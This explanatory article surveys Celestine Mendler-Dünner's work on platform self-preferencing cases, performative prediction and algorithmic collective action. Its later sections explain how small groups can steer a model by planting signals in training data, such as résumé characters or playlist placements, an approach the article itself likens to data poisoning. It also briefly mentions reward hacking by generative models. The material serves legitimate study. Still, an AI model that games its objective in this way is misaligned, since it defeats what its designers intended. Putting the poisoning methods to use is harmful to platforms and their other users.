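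Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors haven't measured any of this. An experiment could test the steering part of the allegation by estimating how many shoppers buy an offer when it is in the Buy Box and how many when it isn't. The claim that sellers then raise their prices on other sites is a separate causal claim, and testing it would require studying sellers.

The court hasn't tried the case yet. Amazon asked the judge on 16 October 2026 to dismiss part of it. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides have also argued over whether the trial should start in late March, since a California judge called a January start for a state trial against Amazon unrealistic. At the end of November, *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) still gave 29 March 2027 as the date for a trial in Seattle before a judge without a jury. The FTC's newer suit, over what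 advertisers paid in Amazon's advertising auctions, is a separate case. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* puts the alleged overcharge at more than $20 billion.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU now also has a general rule against self-preferencing, where a platform ranks or displays its own services above those of rivals. Article 6(5) of the 2022 Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", large platforms that the Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper must not treat its own services more favourably in ranking than similar services from other companies, and its ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory.

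The Commission designated Alphabet in September 2023, and the rule has applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024. The Commission opened proceedings less than three weeks later. In 2025, Google maintained that the changes it had already made were enough, according to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026). On 23 July 2026 the Commission decided they weren't and fined Google €460 million. It found that Google gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results, among others, better positions and enhanced visuals that similar outside services didn't get.

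Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. It had begun testing new layouts before the decision. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes the changes for free services such as hotels and flights as substantial progress, but the Commission was still assessing the changes for shopping ads and sports. In a *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), rail, airline and hotel groups welcomed the decision but said it was still unresolved how compliance would work in practice. A remedy test would be useful in disputes like this.

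The rest of the €890 million is a fine for Google's "anti-steering" terms in its app store. Steering here means that app developers direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, which is almost the reverse of how Mendler-Dünner uses the word. The appeal covered in Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) concerns a separate order to share search data with competitors.

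Mendler-Dünner doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the DMA or on the fine. In the experiment paper, the DMA comes up only in the title of a cited report.

### Objections

Measuring an effect isn't enough to determine whether conduct is unlawful. Every search engine has to rank some result first, and that result will take clicks from the second even if the engine is impartial. The 0.19 measured for Google would be the same whether or not Google ranked results honestly. To show self-preferencing, an authority also has to show that the platform treats its own services differently from others.

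Under the DMA, the size of the effect may matter even less, because Article 6(5) prohibits more favourable treatment without setting a minimum loss of traffic. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, the Commission found that Google had favoured services including a browser-based solitaire game, whose traffic is presumably not a major competition problem. Experiments seem more useful for deciding which cases deserve attention and whether a remedy worked than for proving a breach of this rule.

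Clicks also don't show whether users are better off. A shopper who clicks on a box may have found what they wanted, and removing the box may make the page worse for them. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) quotes the complaint that the Commission's decision amounts to "product degradation driven by a small group of self-serving complainants". Powermeter can't test this claim because it recorded users' clicks but not their satisfaction.

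The International Center for Law and Economics, a US think tank whose funders have included Google, argues that early intervention in AI assistants can distort a market that is still changing. The argument needs careful checking because of that funding, but it has some force. A rule about prominence on a page of links may not suit a product that writes one answer, and a regulator who fixes the design too early could protect the wrong services. The Commission hasn't settled how its decision applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's AI-written search answers, and is still discussing this with Google.

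This objection is stronger against rules like the DMA's than against Mendler-Dünner's proposals, since a regulator can run an experiment without telling anyone how to design a product. But a changing market makes her existing numbers less useful. Powermeter stopped collecting data in January 2024, and the effect of moving a link from first to second place is a poor guide to what happens when an AI answer mentions one shop and leaves out another. Waiting also has drawbacks. In the Google Shopping case, seven years passed between the fine and the final judgment.

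## The risks she sees for society and who can act on them

Competition authorities mostly deal with very large firms and the rivals who complain about them. A bank's credit model or a police department's crime forecast can also change the lives of the people it scores, usually with no rival to complain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue in their survey that checking such a model's accuracy can miss its effects on people.

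### When the data never contradict the model

Accuracy is an especially poor guide for performatively stable models, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to echo chambers. They cite predictive policing as one case of harmful feedback. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but last month the police happened to record 11 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on these records sends every patrol to the first district. If the police record crimes only where they patrol, next month's records will show crime in the first district and none in the second. The forecast then looks perfect, although the first district gets all the police stops and the second gets no protection.

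When a borrower defaults, the lender loses money and the borrower also becomes poorer, but standard machine learning only counts the lender's loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a 2018 paper, co-written by Hardt, which found that common fairness rules don't always help a disadvantaged group in the long run. For example, suppose a repaid loan raises a credit score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. A bank approves more people from one group to satisfy a fairness rule, and 60% of the new borrowers repay. Their scores change by 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10 points on average, even though the rule was supposed to help them.

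They also mention reward hacking in generative models, where a model does well on its stated objective in a way its designers didn't want. For instance, a system that rewrites posts to attract more replies might learn from the replies that angry posts work best, which an accuracy test wouldn't reveal.

These cases show that harmful feedback can happen, but not how common it is. They support Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's proposal to judge systems on performativity as well as accuracy, but a performativity score would be harder to interpret than an accuracy score. More accuracy is normally better, but more performativity can be good, as when a dropout warning gets students help, or bad, as in the policing example, so evaluators would also have to decide which changes they want.

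The survey doesn't offer a standard for that decision. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, complain that fairness researchers have focused on bias and discrimination and given little attention to the ethics of performative prediction. They argue that systems that steer the world create new responsibilities for developers, deployers and regulators.

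### What she has said herself

Mendler-Dünner's own public statements are more general. In ELLIS's *Spotlight on Celestine Mendler-Dünner* (November 2025), she says she wants to establish scientific foundations that "center society in the study of AI", for use in system design, policy guardrails and community efforts. When she left for Zurich in 2026, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen paraphrased her as saying that academic freedom had let her and her colleagues pursue questions of common good, and not only work with immediate economic value.

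She doesn't mention catastrophic risk or loss of control over AI in either statement. ML Anthology's *Mendler-Dünner, Celestine* lists 20 publications up to 2025, none with these subjects in its title. Researchers often have opinions on things they don't publish about, so this doesn't show whether she is worried about these risks.

### How a small group can steer a model

The "community efforts" in her statement fit her research on what users and workers can do with their own data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), she, Hardt, Eric Mazumdar and Tijana Zrnic developed a theory of algorithmic collective action, in which participants coordinate changes to their data or behaviour to influence what a platform's model learns. They point out that one user contributes too little data to change a large platform's model, but even a small group may contribute enough.

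Suppose a share α of freelancers on a job platform join a collective. Each member adds an agreed signal to their résumé, such as an unusual character, and gives it the label the collective wants, such as "web developer". The platform trains a classifier on everybody's data. The collective's success, S, is the probability that the classifier gives that label to a randomly chosen résumé once someone adds the signal to it. If a share ξ of ordinary résumés already contain the signal, and the classifier is optimal for its training data, then

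S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) ξ

The proof relies on the fact that an optimal classifier gives each possible résumé its most common label in the data. Members all use the same label, so they can fail to get it only on résumés for which outsiders supply at least as much data as they do. Outsiders' résumés with the signal make up (1 − α)ξ of all the data, so members can fail on at most that amount of their own share α. Their failure rate is therefore at most (1 − α)ξ/α.

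If 1% of people take part, the collective is guaranteed to succeed at least 90% of the time when the signal occurs in 0.1% of ordinary data, but only at least 1% of the time when it occurs in 1%. The signal therefore has to be rare compared with the collective's size.

Members often can't change the label. For example, a video creator usually can't tell the platform that a video is high quality. In that case, only members who already have the desired label plant the signal. If every kind of data point has at least a 10% chance of having that label, the guarantee in the example drops from 90% to 10%.

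Hardt and colleagues tested the theory in over 2,000 training runs on almost 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a model that predicted up to ten IT skills for each person. When the collective could change both text and labels, it reliably controlled the predictions with fewer than 125 altered résumés, under 0.5% of the training data. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés with the target skill to get that skill among the predictions, and the skill wasn't reliably the top prediction. Longer training made the model easier to steer, as the theory suggests, because a model that fits its data well also fits the collective's data well.

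Controlling a prediction is useful only if the prediction changes something, so a platform's influence over people also gives them a reason to try to control its predictions. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider a platform whose promotion adds β to a seller's revenue. A collective with success rate S gains Sβ per member on average, compared with no promotion. If promotion is worth €100 and S is 0.9, the gain is €90. That figure overstates the benefit of organising, since the platform might have promoted some members anyway. If it would have promoted 30% of them, organising adds €60.

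### Promoting a song

Music streaming is a more realistic test because fans can change playlists without touching any labels. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied fans who each add one new song to a playlist they own. They used a public version of a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed and trained it on one million Spotify playlists.

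The fans' advantage comes from choosing where to put the song. The recommender suggests only a fixed number of songs for each playlist, so a song that just misses the cutoff isn't recommended at all. If fans scatter the song at random, it will probably miss the cutoff everywhere. Putting it directly after the least popular song in each playlist works better because the recommender has little data on what else follows that song. Their song then has few competitors, and a single placement can be enough to get it recommended.

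Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure amplification by dividing the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song by the share of playlists the fans changed.

| Share of playlists changed | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the least popular song | Playlists for which the model then recommends the song |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | 0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
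| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Amplification is the share of playlists the song reached divided by the share the collective controlled. The best amplification was about 25, which gave the song 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that occurred equally often in the training data. That is impressive for a few hundred fans, but the song still reached well under 1% of playlists. Larger collectives did better by placing the song before popular songs. With 2% of playlists, they achieved an amplification of about 10, so the song reached roughly a fifth of all playlists.

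Fans need to know which songs are unpopular across the whole platform. The researchers showed that public stream counts can substitute for this information. Using counts from 2024, a collective with 1% of the playlists got over 85% of the amplification it would have had with full information, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017.

The promotion did little harm to other users. Even with large collectives, the promoted song displaced a relevant one in fewer than 15% of the cases where the model recommended it, and the lost recommendations were spread across artists of all levels of popularity. But the researchers tested this on a model they had trained themselves. On a live service, listeners' reactions to the song would enter the next round of training, so the effect could grow if they liked it or disappear if they skipped it.

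### Acting alone and acting together

In *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025) examine whether users could do just as well individually by trying to stay one step ahead of each other. A job applicant might avoid a popular buzzword, for example, because she expects the model to stop rewarding it once everyone uses it. In their framework, a level-1 user responds to the current model, and a level-2 user responds to the model that would result if everyone else were level 1. Higher levels continue in the same way.

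They prove that if the feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge, it converges to the same stable model whatever the users' levels, so deeper thinkers end up no better off in the long run. Deeper thinking only makes retraining converge faster. If each round of retraining leaves at most 40% of the distance to the stable model when users are level 1, it leaves at most 16% when they are level 2.

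Users can do better by coordinating, because a group chooses its data knowing that the platform will train on it. Coordination helps when the aims of the platform and its users partly overlap. If their aims are identical, selfish choices are already best for everyone. If their aims are directly opposed, users lose whatever they gain by moving the model, because the platform judges them on the distorted data.

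Suppose a platform wants to predict accurately what pay workers expect. The workers currently expect €10 an hour but would like the platform to predict €14. If only one worker reports €14, the prediction doesn't change, but if all of them do, an accurate model predicts €14. The platform still has an accurate model, and the workers get the prediction they wanted. This example follows one in the paper, which assumes that people lose nothing by changing their label (here, the pay they report). A real worker who asks for €14 might lose the job to someone who asks for €10. Zhu and colleagues also find that a bigger collective doesn't always give its members a higher average benefit.

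### Getting people to join

The cost of taking part was central to #DeclineNow, a campaign in which couriers for the delivery company DoorDash declined low-paid orders to push up pay. A courier who declines an order immediately loses that pay if someone else takes the order, while couriers who stay out of the campaign benefit from any general rise in pay. Participants in such a campaign try to influence a system while it is running, without first changing its training data. Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner built a mathematical model of the interaction between drivers and a delivery platform. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues write in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) that the campaign inspired the model.

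Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues describe this free-rider problem with a formula. If joining costs c, members get a benefit equal to the success rate S, and outsiders get a fraction γ of that benefit, then joining is worthwhile when S > c/(1 − γ). With a cost of 0.2 and outsiders getting half the benefit, the threshold is a success rate of 40%, above which the collective sustains itself. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the threshold is 200%, which no success rate can reach. The résumé trick may be close to the second case, because anyone who learns the secret character can use it without helping to plant it.

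Mendler-Dünner was also one of six organisers of a workshop on the subject on 6 December 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025). The joint statement on the workshop's website says that machine learning expertise can help communities take part in shaping AI systems and counter the centralisation of power. It presents this as a complement to firms' own efforts to build fair and responsible AI.

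### Advice that defeats itself

Many people can also change a platform's data without organising, by following the same advice. Some decision systems give rejected applicants "recourse", which is advice on what to change before they reapply. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025), Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors ask whether the advice still works after the model has learned from the people who followed it.

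Their example is a company that uses a model to screen software engineers. It might tell rejected applicants to get a master's degree or to show more activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches people something, but software can generate GitHub activity for them. Suppose 80 of 100 very active applicants are qualified, and the company invites any group in which at least half are qualified. Then 100 rejected applicants, of whom 10 are qualified, follow the advice and automate their activity. Only 90 of the 200 very active applicants are now qualified, or 45%, so the retrained model rejects them all. The advice fails the people who followed it and also hurts the 80 qualified applicants who were already very active.

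König and colleagues conclude that recourse should recommend changes only to causes of the outcome, such as education, and not to its effects, such as GitHub activity. In their experiments, a method that did this stayed valid in a wide range of settings, while two standard methods often didn't. The conclusion is convincing if the company's cutoff stays fixed, as the theory assumes. But if the company has only 20 interview slots, a hundred new master's degrees won't add any, and many applicants will have spent years following advice that no longer helps them.

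### Noise, rivals and misuse

The bound on collective action assumes that every member carries out the plan perfectly. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who used the wrong character or put it in the wrong places. In some settings, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A collective with 0.25% of the data, in which 10% of members made mistakes, did better than one twice as large in which 40% made mistakes. Such mistakes are a serious practical problem for a campaign that recruits strangers online, although simple instructions or an app could reduce them.

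Rival collectives are a problem mainly when their signals overlap. The guarantee from Karan and colleagues no longer holds if another group of the same size uses the same character to get a different label, but the other group's data don't weaken it if they use a character that never appears in the first group's résumés. Conflict is harder to avoid in recommendations, because a platform has limited slots, so one song's extra recommendations have to come from others. If every artist's fans adopted the playlist strategy, much of the advantage would presumably cancel out.

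Platforms can also respond. They could delete unusual characters from résumés before training, which would defeat the simplest strategy with almost no downside. Battiloro and colleagues cite a finding that differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, can make collective action less successful. Stopping training early also weakens collectives, but it generally makes the platform's model less accurate. An ordinary-looking playlist with one extra song is much harder to filter out than unusual characters. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner leave the platform's defences to future work.

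One objection, which worries platforms more than campaigners, is that this kind of collective action is just data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts a model by tampering with its training data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues accept that the mathematics is related but call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because participants are legitimately pursuing their own interests with their own data. That is a reasonable distinction between motives, but the bound applies equally to underpaid freelancers and to fraudsters. The smaller the group that can steer a model, the less reason there is to think that the group represents the platform's other users.

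Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that popular artists could use their strategy to get even more exposure, and that one person with many playlists could use it for private gain. In their experiment, 200 fans with one playlist each would have exactly the same effect as one person with 200 accounts, because the training data would be identical. A platform that wanted to allow the fans but stop the single person would have to find out who owns the accounts.
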